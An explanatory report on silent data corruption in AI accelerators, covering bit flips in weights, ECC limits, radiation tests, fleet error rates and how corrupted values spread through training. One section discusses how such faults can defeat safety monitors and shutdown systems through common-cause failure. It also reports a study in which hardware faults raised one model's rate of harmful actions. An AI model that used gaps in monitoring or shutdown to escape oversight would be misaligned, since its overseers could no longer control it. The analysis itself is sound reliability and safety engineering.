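# Hardware faults and silent data corruption as threats to AI safety guarantees

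## What hardware faults are and which safety guarantees depend on hardware

A hardware fault is a physical flaw or disturbance that makes a computer chip store or calculate a wrong value. Some faults stop the program or trigger an error message. Others produce no error signal, and the software continues with the wrong value. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC).

SDC is rare on any one chip, but companies that develop large AI models encounter it routinely because they run tens of thousands of accelerators at once, for months. (Accelerators are chips for the large matrix calculations of AI models. The main kinds are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs.) Google sees SDC in its TPU clusters every one to two weeks, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 faulty GPUs from the training clusters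 of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

Silent errors matter for AI safety because safety guarantees depend on hardware and mostly assume that it computes what the software specifies. A safety guarantee, broadly, is any assurance that a system will stay within limits. Developers rely on mathematical proofs, good behavior that a model learned in training, monitors that check what the model does, and the ability to stop it.

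### One number with one wrong bit

A machine learning model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. Inference is the use of the trained model, with its weights fixed.

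Many models keep their weights in a format named bfloat16, which packs a number into 16 bits. One bit gives the sign *s*, eight bits form a whole number *E* (the exponent), and seven bits form a whole number *F* (the fraction). For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128).

For the weight 0.5, *s* is 0, *E* is 126 and *F* is 0. A bit flip is a fault that changes one bit of the stored weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Its effect depends almost entirely on which bit changes.

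| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.504 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The change to 0.504 is a single rounding step, since bfloat16 has no number between 0.5 and 0.504. The sign flip reverses the weight's contribution, but −0.5 is an ordinary weight, so a check for values of implausible size would not catch it. The exponent flip multiplies the weight by 2^128. Most weights in a trained model are smaller than 1, and their top exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit in nearly any weight would make it enormous. The size of the error depends on the format. In float16, an older 16-bit format with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

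In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD measured which fraction bits can flip without doing much harm. They ran 16 models for text, images and speech and flipped the same bit position in every number of a chosen intermediate result. In bfloat16, flips in the lowest four fraction bits reduced task quality by less than 1% in most kinds of model and caused no sharp loss in text-to-image generators, the most sensitive kind. The harmless region covered the lowest six of the ten fraction bits in float16 and the lowest 15 of the 23 in the 32-bit format. Flips in higher fraction bits did more damage, and flips in the exponent made the output collapse.

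The test corrupted every number at once, so the harmless region is probably wider for a single bit flip. But the test measured average quality over many inputs. A flip that doesn't affect the average can still change a particular answer, and a safety guarantee may depend on that answer.

### Where faults come from

Particle strikes are the best-known cause of hardware faults. Cosmic rays hitting the upper atmosphere produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground. In orbit, protons hit the chip directly. A strike can leave electric charge in the silicon, and enough charge in the wrong place turns a stored 0 into a 1 or sends a false pulse through a logic circuit.

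Voltage dips and hot spots can cause faults by slowing a chip's transistors. Signals have to pass through a chain of transistors and settle within each clock tick, and a signal that arrives late may leave the wrong bit behind. Designers allow a margin for this, but the margin reduces speed and increases power use. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links smaller transistors and lower operating voltages to GPUs' growing susceptibility to soft errors.

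Some chips also leave the factory with a flaw. An accelerator contains billions of transistors, and tests can cover only a tiny share of the inputs its circuits will receive in use. A multiplier that fails only for certain pairs of numbers can pass every test and go into service.

Other chips develop faults after they enter service. Of the SDC cases that Zheng and colleagues traced, 25% were found in tests before the chips entered service. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The chip vendor's analysis suggests that constant heavy calculation causes electrical stress, which slowly changes the resistance of the circuits until they produce wrong results. Error rates typically rose once a GPU had begun to fail. The sample is small and comes from one company, and Zheng and colleagues expect the timing to vary with the chip generation, cooling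 and workload. Still, the findings suggest that a good inspection on arrival is not enough.

Engineers distinguish soft errors from defective devices. A soft error is a one-off fault in healthy hardware, typically caused by a particle strike, and rerunning the calculation gives the right result. A defective device has a lasting flaw that corrupts results repeatedly, so it must be found and removed. Most silent data corruption incidents at ByteDance came from defective devices.

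In practice, a hardware defect can be hard to tell apart from a one-off fault. ByteDance's engineers tested defective GPUs using deterministic replay, which reruns a computation under conditions where healthy hardware must give a bit-for-bit identical result. On each GPU, they replayed the workloads that had first raised an alert. The share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% on some GPUs to 10^-6 percent, or one in a hundred million, on others. Anyone who reruns a calculation on a GPU that fails this rarely will almost certainly get a correct result, and may well attribute the original error to a stray particle.

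Whatever its cause, a fault can have one of three outcomes. It may be masked, meaning that the final result stays the same because, for example, the program overwrites the wrong value before using it, multiplies it by zero, or rounds the difference away. It may lead to a reported error or a crash. Or it may be silent, meaning that the program produces a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error.

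Whether a fault counts as masked or silent depends on how a study compares outputs. Chai and colleagues count any change in any token (a word or piece of a word) of the model's output as silent data corruption, even when the answer remains correct. Studies that compare average scores would count many of the same faults as harmless, so the percentages from the two approaches are not directly comparable.

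A real hardware fault can corrupt more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a fault-injection campaign, which introduced simulated faults into a production-class GPU and measured their effects. The campaign simulated the GPU at the level of individual logic gates and took more than three million simulator hours. Which bits went wrong and where in the output the errors appeared depended on one another. Experiments that flip single bits at random need less computation and are far more common, but their results may not match how a real defect behaves.

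### What error-correcting codes protect

The standard defence for memory is the error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that small numbers of bit flips can be corrected or at least detected. Mubarik and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, which adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, increasing storage by 12.5%. It corrects any one flip and detects any two.

In a simple version, the positions of the 64 data bits and the first seven check bits are numbered from 1 to 71. Each number is a sum of one or more of the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. For instance, 37 is 32 + 4 + 1. Each value defines a group of all the positions whose sum includes it, and each group has one check bit. When the memory stores a word, a circuit sets each group's check bit so that the group contains an even number of 1s. The eighth check bit does the same for the whole word. When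 the memory reads the word back, the circuit counts the 1s again.

- **One flip, at position 37.** Groups 1, 4 and 32 now come out odd, and 1 + 4 + 32 gives the position of the error. The count for the whole word is odd too, as it must be after a single flip. The circuit inverts bit 37 and the data are right again.
- **Two flips, at 37 and 6.** Position 6 is 4 + 2, so the two flips cancel in group 4. Groups 1, 2 and 32 come out odd and point to position 35, which is healthy. But the count for the whole word is even, which rules out a single flip. The circuit changes nothing and reports an uncorrectable error.
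- **Three flips, at 37, 6 and 9.** Groups 2, 8 and 32 come out odd and point to position 42. The count for the whole word is odd, exactly as after a single flip. The circuit therefore "corrects" the healthy bit 42, passes on a word with four wrong bits, and records a successful repair.
- **Four flips, at 37, 6, 9 and 42.** Every count is even. The word passes as clean.

The circuit can report an error for some triple flips, because they point to a position above 71, which does not exist. Manufacturers also arrange the groups in other ways and use stronger codes, which raise the number of flips that a memory can handle. Every code still has a limit, and flips that come in clusters are the most likely to exceed it.

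A more basic limit is that ECC protects only stored data, so it can't detect a value that was already wrong when it arrived. The circuit derives the check bits from whatever value it receives. If a faulty multiplier returns 46 for 6 × 7, the memory computes check bits for 46, and they will match the stored value at every later reading. In the ByteDance cases, both processor and GPU memory had ECC, and Zheng and colleagues found that the corruption arose in the circuits that calculate, not in either memory. Catching arithmetic errors requires separate checks, which take extra computation.

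### What a particle beam does to an AI accelerator

Particle strikes are infrequent on the ground, so researchers test chips in particle beams, where minutes of exposure can match years of normal use. Google tested a TPU this way because it hopes to run AI computing on solar-powered satellites, an effort named Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, the first for a chip of this kind. The researchers used a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, to fire 67-megaelectronvolt protons at a Trillium TPU while it ran memory tests, pure calculation and a transformer, the type of model behind current language models.

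Radiation harms chips in two ways, and the test covered both. The first is cumulative damage, in which charge builds up in the insulating layers and degrades the chip. Google estimated that a shielded satellite in the intended orbit would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and showed irregularities from 2,000 rad. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, the highest dose in the test. Cumulative damage is therefore unlikely to end such a mission.

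The second kind of harm is a single strike that changes a bit or a signal. The results for this kind were less reassuring than for the first. The last column of the table divides the five-year dose by the dose per event.

| Event | Dose per event | Events in five years (750 rad) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result on the TPU | 14.4–20 rad | 38–52 |
| TPU memory error that ECC detected but could not correct | 44 rad | 17 |
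| System crash, per TPU chip | about 5,000 rad | 0.15 |
| Crash or reboot from the host computer's processor | 450 rad | 1.7 |
| Crash or reboot from the host computer's memory | 400 rad | 1.9 |

The processor's computing logic and small on-chip memory were the most sensitive parts, and their errors were mainly silent. Silent errors occurred two to three times as often as memory errors that ECC reported, and hundreds of times as often as TPU system crashes. A proton beam only approximates the mixture of protons and cosmic rays in orbit, and the protons lost some energy before reaching the chip, so the exact figures are uncertain and matter less here than the order of the rows.

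Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip with one silent error per 17 rad, giving one answer per second, would fail on about one in three million answers. They call this rate likely acceptable for inference but leave open whether it is acceptable for training. Errors are a bigger problem in training because many chips work on the same job. One chip at that rate has about nine silent errors a year, but a training job on 10,000 such chips would have one roughly every six minutes, and each could pass into the weights that all the chips share.

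*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips, the traditional answer, because they cost too much and lag several generations behind. It proposes to manage single radiation strikes with error-correcting codes or with procedures that detect errors and recover from them. Google's own data support detection and recovery, because many of the problems began in the logic, where codes on the large memory cannot catch them.

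Google launched a satellite on 1 October 2026 to test four TPUs in orbit and plans to operate it for a year, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Beals (2026), who leads the project, announced the satellite's first response on 30 October in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the satellite can power only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. The heat and radiation tests had not yet taken place at the start of November.

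A smaller beam test shows what silent corruption looks like to an operator. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on a programmable chip, in blocks of 100 pictures drawn from a pool of ten. In one block, the first 61 answers were right, but the next 39 were all "bird", although the pool contained no pictures of birds. The program kept answering at its usual pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal. The wrong answers continued until a scheduled reload of the chip ended the block.

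Over the whole campaign, Memon and colleagues recorded two silent episodes and seven failures that interrupted the work. The board had no ECC on its main memory and no added protection, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in a data centre. The record of the 39 birds is more useful. The experimenters recognised the failure because they had the correct label for every picture, but an operator relying only on the health indicators would have had no reason to intervene.

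The atmosphere stops most of this radiation before it reaches the ground, so the rates measured in the beam do not apply there. But the calculating circuits may be the weak point on the ground as well. At ByteDance, where ageing rather than protons is a leading suspected cause, the errors also arose in these circuits and ECC missed them.

### Four kinds of guarantee and what each assumes

An AI service consists of far more than weights. According to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), radiation or ageing can affect intermediate results, compiler output, drivers, operating system state, the decisions of the scheduler that assigns work to machines, and network packets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) names several safety measures, including model alignment, sandboxing (confining the model to a sealed-off environment), safeguards that block outputs, and monitoring. All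 of these involve programs that run on chips, so the same faults can affect them.

Mathematical proofs rest on the strictest assumption about hardware. A proof might establish that a neural network steering a vehicle never commands an angle above a certain limit, for any sensor reading within a given range. But the proof is about a mathematical object with given weights and rules of arithmetic, so it applies to a real vehicle only if the chip holds exactly those weights and performs exactly that arithmetic. If a bit flips in one weight, the vehicle runs a different function. That function may well respect the limit too, since most flips change a weight only slightly, but the proof no longer establishes that it does.

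Few claims about large language models are stated as theorems. Developers are moving instead towards safety cases, which *OpenAI's Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". A safety case can still hold when hardware is imperfect if it includes an estimate of how often the hardware fails and what happens when it does. Engineers in other safety-critical industries state failure rates in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures expected per billion hours of a device's operation.

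The evidence for trained safety behaviour, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests, comes from tests. Developers test the trained model and expect it to behave the same way in use. For that to hold, the training chips must have computed the weights well enough, the weights must reach the data centre that serves users unchanged, and the chips there must compute much as the test chips did. None of this requires bit-for-bit accuracy, provided that errors too small to damage the model's general ability are also too small to damage its safety behaviour.

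Early evidence on that claim is mixed. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) found in one set of experiments that random bit faults raised the rate of harmful actions in Qwen3.6-27B from 33.3% to 42.2%. In two other models the rate fell slightly, from 5.6% to 3.4% in one and from 5.6% to 4.5% in the other.

Monitoring also assumes that the monitor and the model fail independently. A monitor is a separate program or model that checks another model's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and it is useful when it is right and the model is wrong. Two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand cases will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. A monitor that runs on the same defective device as the model may fail at the same moment and for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The monitor must also distinguish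 a safe result from a failed check, because a corrupted score that falls on the safe side of the threshold looks the same as a correct one.

Of the safety guarantees, shutdown depends least on the model and most on everything around it. Someone or something must decide to stop the system, the order must reach the right machines, and those machines must carry it out, possibly while other parts are already failing. *OpenAI's Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe because a failure leads to the safe state. This protects against a crash of the control system, but silent corruption can leave the control system running and passing its health checks with the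 wrong machine on its list.

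## How often AI fleets compute wrong results without warning

Companies first measured silent data corruption in central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers. CPUs matter for AI because they run much of the software around a model. For example, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system at Meta in which CPUs control which groups of GPUs take part.

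### Defective processors in ordinary data centres

In 2021 Meta reported that one of its machines occasionally calculated the size of a file as zero, which made the file look empty and caused a database to lose files. Meta (2025) describes the symptom as missing rows in an application built on Spark, a program for processing large data sets. Tracing such an error to one chip can take months of engineering time (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*).

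Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described the same problem at Google in *Cores that don't count*. They blamed minor manufacturing defects and reported a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. (A core is one of the independent calculating units on a CPU.) The defective processors made errors on some rarely used instructions, and these errors caused a large data analysis to produce wrong answers.

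Neither company published an exact count, but Wang and colleagues did for more than a million CPUs in Alibaba's cloud. They tested the CPUs over 32 months with 633 programs from the chip manufacturer and found that 361 per million were defective. The manufacturer confirmed every defect. About 326 of the 361 failed a test before entering service. The other 35 passed those tests but failed later regular checks, some only after several rounds.

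Meta's 2025 figure is higher than Alibaba's, at about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for soft errors. Chip makers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial products, according to SIGARCH, a professional association for computer architects. The rate for Alibaba's CPUs was almost four times that target, and Meta's is about ten times the target.

All of these figures measure the share of chips that are defective. An operator can't use them alone to estimate how often a calculation will go wrong, because one defective chip may corrupt a result every hour and another only once a year. That estimate also requires the number of incidents and how long the chips ran.

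### Counts from AI training

The widely repeated figure of one silent data corruption event every week or two began as a forecast in Google's *Gemini* (2023), which gives it as what the company "can expect" at the scale of its models. Google trained the largest model on several groups of 4,096 TPUs but gave neither the total number of chips nor a count of events, so the forecast can't be converted into a rate per chip.

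Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports how often hardware corruption was detected during the model's training. The system immediately repeated any training step (one round of adjusting the weights) with suspicious metrics. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption, which works out to 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700.

Google did not say how long a step took. Salpekar and colleagues give an average of about 20 seconds for normal steps in Meta's large-scale tests. At that speed, a rate of one step in 6,700 would mean one every 37 hours. A defective chip can corrupt several steps before the operator removes it, so new defective chips would appear less often than that.

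*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training job on 16,000 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed six of these interruptions, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption. Ordinary, detectable GPU faults caused far more, with 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory.

A later Meta run used about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of its interruptions, or 5.5%, to a category that combines silent corruption with numerical errors such as NaN, the value stored when a calculation has no valid result. In one case, engineers found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, had jumped by more than ten million.

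The 5.5% figure covers a broader category than the 1.4% figure, and Meta had reduced the number of ordinary GPU faults in the meantime, which increases the share of everything else. The rise therefore does not mean silent corruption became four times as common.

The most thorough count comes from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks calculations during training (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). Over 35 million GPU-hours, it identified 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three led to a visible training failure, such as a loss of NaN. Training continued in the other 15, so an operator who relied on visible failures would have missed them.

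### From counts to rates

Dividing GPU-hours by the number of incidents makes runs of different sizes comparable. ByteDance's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours work out to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 510 FIT. At this rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 19 hours.

The Llama 3 run lasted 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or 20.7 million GPU-hours. Six interruptions in that time work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

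Salpekar and colleagues do not give the length of Meta's later run, but their figures of 678 total interruptions and an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day allow an estimate. If each server held eight GPUs, the run had about 4,000 servers and 9.2 interruptions a day, so it lasted about 74 days and used roughly 57 million GPU-hours.

| Run and type of event | Events | GPU-hours per event | Average interval on 10,000 GPUs | Average interval on 100,000 GPUs |
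|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days | 19 hours |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 days | 5 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions | 6 | 3.5 million | 14 days | 35 hours |
| Meta's later run, interruptions (rough estimate) | 37 | 1.5 million | 6 days | 15 hours |

Meta's Llama 3 count includes only corruption that stopped the job, so the fairer comparison is with ByteDance's three visible failures. On that basis, Llama 3 had more than three times as many incidents per GPU-hour as ByteDance. Comparing the first and third rows directly makes ByteDance's rate look almost twice as high as Llama 3's.

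ByteDance's checks may explain part of this difference, because engineers removed defective GPUs after silent incidents, before those GPUs could cause a visible failure. The counts are also so small that chance could explain the difference. They support only an order-of-magnitude estimate of one known incident every few million GPU-hours.

Ordinary failures are far more frequent than silent corruption. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. At ByteDance's rate of silent incidents, such a cluster would have about 65 failures for every silent incident. But software handles most ordinary failures automatically, and the Llama 3 team had to intervene substantially only three times in 54 days. Meta's investigations of silent corruption and numerical errors in the later run each took several hours to several days.

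### Why the true rates are probably higher

Each method of counting misses some incidents. The Llama 3 figure excludes any corruption that didn't interrupt the job. If five out of six incidents were silent, as at ByteDance, the six interruptions would imply 36 incidents, or one per 580,000 GPU-hours. This estimate is speculative because the ratio comes from only 18 incidents at another company, but it shows how many incidents a count of interruptions could miss.

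Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 includes only errors found by repeating training steps with suspicious metrics, so it would exclude any error too small to disturb those metrics.

ByteDance's system checked the calculations directly, but it ran some checks on only a sample to save computing time. Other tests found one more defective GPU, whose errors arose in a part of the model the system did not cover. Another GPU triggered six warnings in a month, but engineers could not reproduce the fault with existing diagnostic tools. Lei and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out further undetected corruption.

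Experience with CPUs also suggests that the number of corruptions found depends on the test. Meta (2022) compared short tests that run alongside normal work with longer tests on machines out of service for maintenance. The short tests found 70% of the known corruptions within 15 days, while the longer tests could take about six months to find the same ones. But only the longer tests could find the remaining 30%. A company that used only one method would have reported fewer corruptions on the same machines.

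SIGARCH calls measuring the rate of silent errors a contradiction in terms. An operator can count only the errors that some check has exposed, and can't tell from that count how many others went undetected.

The counts can also be too high. Lei and colleagues' system raised an alarm over a software bug that had overwritten part of the memory and at first looked like a hardware fault. Meta lists silent data corruption in the Llama 3 run among "suspected" hardware problems, so some of the six interruptions attributed to it may have had another cause. ByteDance's count of 18 incidents is more reliable because engineers reproduced the corruption on the GPUs involved.

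### Why incidents cluster on a few chips

The rates above are averages over many GPUs that work correctly and a few that fail repeatedly. ByteDance's 18 incidents came from 13 GPUs. Failures were more concentrated in Meta's later run, where engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. After a ByteDance GPU produced one error, the next could follow within seconds or take days.

For a single training run, the number of defective GPUs matters more than the average number of incidents. A 30-day run on 10,000 GPUs uses 7.2 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rates, it would have an average of 3.7 detected incidents from 2.7 defective GPUs. If defective GPUs occur independently, about 7% of such runs would have none. A run could have many more incidents than average if one of its GPUs fails often and nobody removes it.

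Because incidents cluster on a few chips, removing those chips can reduce the rate. ByteDance detected 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, and Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to removing defective GPUs. That explanation is plausible, but 18 incidents are too few to establish it. Even with a constant rate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

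### Why ByteDance found lasting defects

All 18 incidents came from GPUs with lasting defects. Lei and colleagues found no soft errors, which fits Meta's estimate that defects are about a thousand times as common as soft errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) likewise attributes most corruption in large training runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress.

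ECC accounts for part of the difference because it removes most soft errors in memory from the count. The detection method may also contribute, since a check that samples calculations has only one chance to catch a soft error but many chances to catch a defective GPU.

The two ByteDance studies differ in how much they can show about soft errors. Zheng and colleagues selected GPUs whose faults they could confirm, mostly by replaying the calculations, so their sample could not include healthy GPUs that had a one-off error. Lei and colleagues' system repeated calculations during training and compared the results, so a one-off error would also have caused a mismatch. It found none in 35 million GPU-hours, which is meaningful evidence that such errors are rare.

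ByteDance found no silent soft errors in 35 million GPU-hours, but this does not show that they never happen. When a count is zero, a standard rule puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate at three divided by the period of observation. Here that is three per 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 12 million. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could therefore have a silent soft error every five days without contradicting ByteDance's result. The limit would be higher if the sampled checks missed some errors.

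A lasting defect can also look like a soft error for a while. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in a GPU, Lei and colleagues restarted the GPU, which then passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted data again, and the tool found the same fault. In another case, ECC missed a single flipped bit in GPU memory. Zheng and colleagues had no such case among their GPUs.

### When defects appear

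Tests before service caught 90% of the defective CPUs at Alibaba but only 25% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, which found many defects about a year later.

Ageing is one explanation for the late failures. A related one, from *LLM-PRISM* (2026), is that training pushes chips so close to their limits that it can activate hidden defects a factory stress test would probably miss. Meta also reports devices that fail its checks only after months of use, which it interprets as wear.

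But engineers may find a defect long after it arose. A GPU that fails as rarely as some of ByteDance's did in replays could have been faulty from the first day and run for a year before anyone noticed. Still, error rates usually rise after the first failure, which supports ageing as a cause in at least some cases.

The difference between the companies may also reflect their tests. Alibaba's figure comes from a single set of test programs, run both before and during service. ByteDance found 13 of its 23 defective GPUs when they disrupted training, and the other ten through offline tests that used real training work. If Alibaba's programs were poor at detecting faults that appear only in real work, the share caught before service would look higher than it was. Wang and colleagues did find defective CPUs that the programs could not detect.

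ByteDance's timeline covers roughly the first year of service, so it cannot show whether failures become more common in the second or third year. This matters for inference as well as training, because operators may continue to serve models on older GPUs after moving training to newer ones.

### How far the figures apply elsewhere

Defect rates can vary widely between chip designs. Wang and colleagues compared nine CPU designs, with hundreds of thousands of samples of each, and found between 8 and 929 defective CPUs per million, depending on the design. Newer designs were not consistently better. No comparable study exists for accelerators, but if GPU designs vary as much as CPU designs, a defect rate measured on one generation could be badly wrong for the next.

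Operators also screen their chips differently. ByteDance runs strict stress tests on its GPUs before adding them to a training cluster. Its rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours therefore covers only GPUs that passed those tests, and an operator with weaker tests should expect a higher rate.

Whether a defective chip produces errors also depends on the computation it runs. Lei and colleagues multiplied the same matrices at different scales on one of ByteDance's defective GPUs, and errors appeared only within certain ranges of values. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs that produced errors only in particular operations or number formats. The same GPU could therefore be reliable in one company's training and corrupt data in another's, or start producing errors when its owner switches to a new model.

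All the accelerator rates here come from training, where thousands of chips work on one job and an error can show up in metrics that engineers watch closely. Meta warns that a persistent fault in inference can affect thousands of users, but it does not say how many such incidents have occurred. Chips may fail about as often in inference, but operators would probably detect a smaller share of the errors because a wrong answer to one user does not show up in a loss curve.

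Better figures would require companies to disclose more. Wang and colleagues suggest that Google and Meta may have withheld exact CPU counts for business reasons. In the summary of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale, NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used in AI training, described the effects of silent corruption on large-scale training and inference as "poorly understood" and gave no failure rate.

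*Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) reports that the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared hardware designs, has set up a working group on silent data corruption. Meta says it has worked since 2023 with Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Arm to define common tests and metrics. Until operators publish comparable results, an estimate for a new cluster has to start from the few counts above and allow for a rate several times higher or lower.

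## What corrupted calculations do to a model in training

Training tolerates many wrong calculations, because each step changes the weights only slightly and later steps keep reducing the loss. But training can copy an error to every machine and preserve it for thousands of steps. The effect depends on the error's size and where in a training step it occurs.

### One wrong value in a training step

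In a large run, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the model turns a batch of text into predictions of the next token, layer by layer. If a faulty multiplier gets one intermediate result wrong, the error enters the following layers, where it often shrinks because they add it to many correct values and rescale the sums to a standard size. Other errors end the run. In one case at ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that a fault had corrupted the data that determines which part of the model processes each token. The program crashed later, when two arrays no longer matched in size.

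Averaging the loss over every token in the batch dilutes the error further. In a batch of a million tokens, an error that adds 10 to the loss on one token raises the average by 0.00001.

The backward pass then computes the gradients, working from the last layer to the first. Take a layer that multiplies its input *x* by its weights *W*, and let *d* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The GPU calculates two products:

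- gradient for this layer's weights = *d* *x*ᵀ
- gradient for the layer before = *W*ᵀ *d*

The weight gradient calculation reuses *x*, so an error in *x* from the forward pass also corrupts the weight gradient. If the multiplier fails during this calculation, the error stays within this layer's weights, but if it fails while calculating the gradient for the previous layer, the error passes into the gradients of all earlier layers.

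Next, the machines average their gradients so that every copy of the model makes the same update. With 1,000 copies, averaging divides one machine's error by 1,000. Averaging makes a small error negligible, but it barely helps against a flipped exponent bit, which can make a gradient 10^30 times too large. It does not help against NaN, because the average of NaN and any numbers is NaN. Every machine then applies the same corrupted average, so the copies still agree and comparing their weights would not reveal the error.

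Two mechanisms limit what a huge gradient can do to the weights. The first is clipping. The program computes the norm of the whole gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and, if the norm exceeds a limit, scales every entry down until the norm equals the limit. The second is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The common AdamW optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient *g* and *v* for its square. Leaving out small corrections, and with typical settings, each step computes

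*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

weight ← weight − *η* × *m*/√*v*

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps.

Suppose the gradient normally has a norm of 2, the clipping limit is 1, and a fault gives one weight a gradient of one million. Clipping divides every gradient by about a million. The corrupted gradient becomes 1, and the norm of the correct gradients shrinks to 0.000002, so this batch has almost no effect on the other weights, which move mainly on the momentum stored in *m*. For the corrupted weight, *m* rises by 0.1 and *v* by 0.001, so *m*/√*v* is about 3.2 and the weight moves by about 3.2*η*, compared with about *η* or less in an ordinary step.

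Clipping and AdamW reduce an enormous error to a modest one, but its effect lasts beyond the step because the optimizer's running averages, *m* and *v*, retain it. The weight moves about 32*η* in total as *m* decays over the next few dozen steps. The average *v* takes about 700 steps to halve, and the weight hardly responds to its correct gradients until *v* has fallen a long way.

Clipping can also fail. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some simulated faults made the gradient norm overflow to infinity. Clipping then divided by infinity, which set every gradient to zero, so in a large run one faulty GPU could cancel a whole step's work on thousands of machines. With clipping off, a single corrupted gradient made *v* infinite, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled.

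The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and the optimizer's averages. Restarting from a corrupted checkpoint restores the error. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU which visibly disturbs the loss once in 10,000 steps can leave ten or more corrupted checkpoints.

### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, measured how large these effects are on real hardware. The researchers took 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Their compiler made the calculations deterministic, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

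The researchers first compared individual components of the model. A transformer layer consists of an attention module, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward module, which processes each position separately. After each module, they counted the wrong values and replaced them with the healthy node's values so that no error could reach the next module.

Twelve of the 15 defective nodes made errors in this test. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from attention's forward pass were wrong. On the mildest, errors appeared in only one kind of calculation, at a rate of about one value in 135 trillion. The errors came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. The largest relative error, on one node, was about 10^13 times the correct value, but relative errors become very large when the correct value is close to zero, so this figure is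 a poor measure of the harm to the model.

The comparison of gradients is more informative. The researchers let errors build up within one training step, then copied the healthy node's weights to the defective node before the next step began. They divided the norm of the error in the gradient by the norm of the correct gradient. The highest ratio in any step was 5.1% on the worst node, and the median across the 15 nodes was 0.8%. Errors of this size need not do much harm, because ordinary training works with gradients that are noisy from being computed on a small sample of the data.

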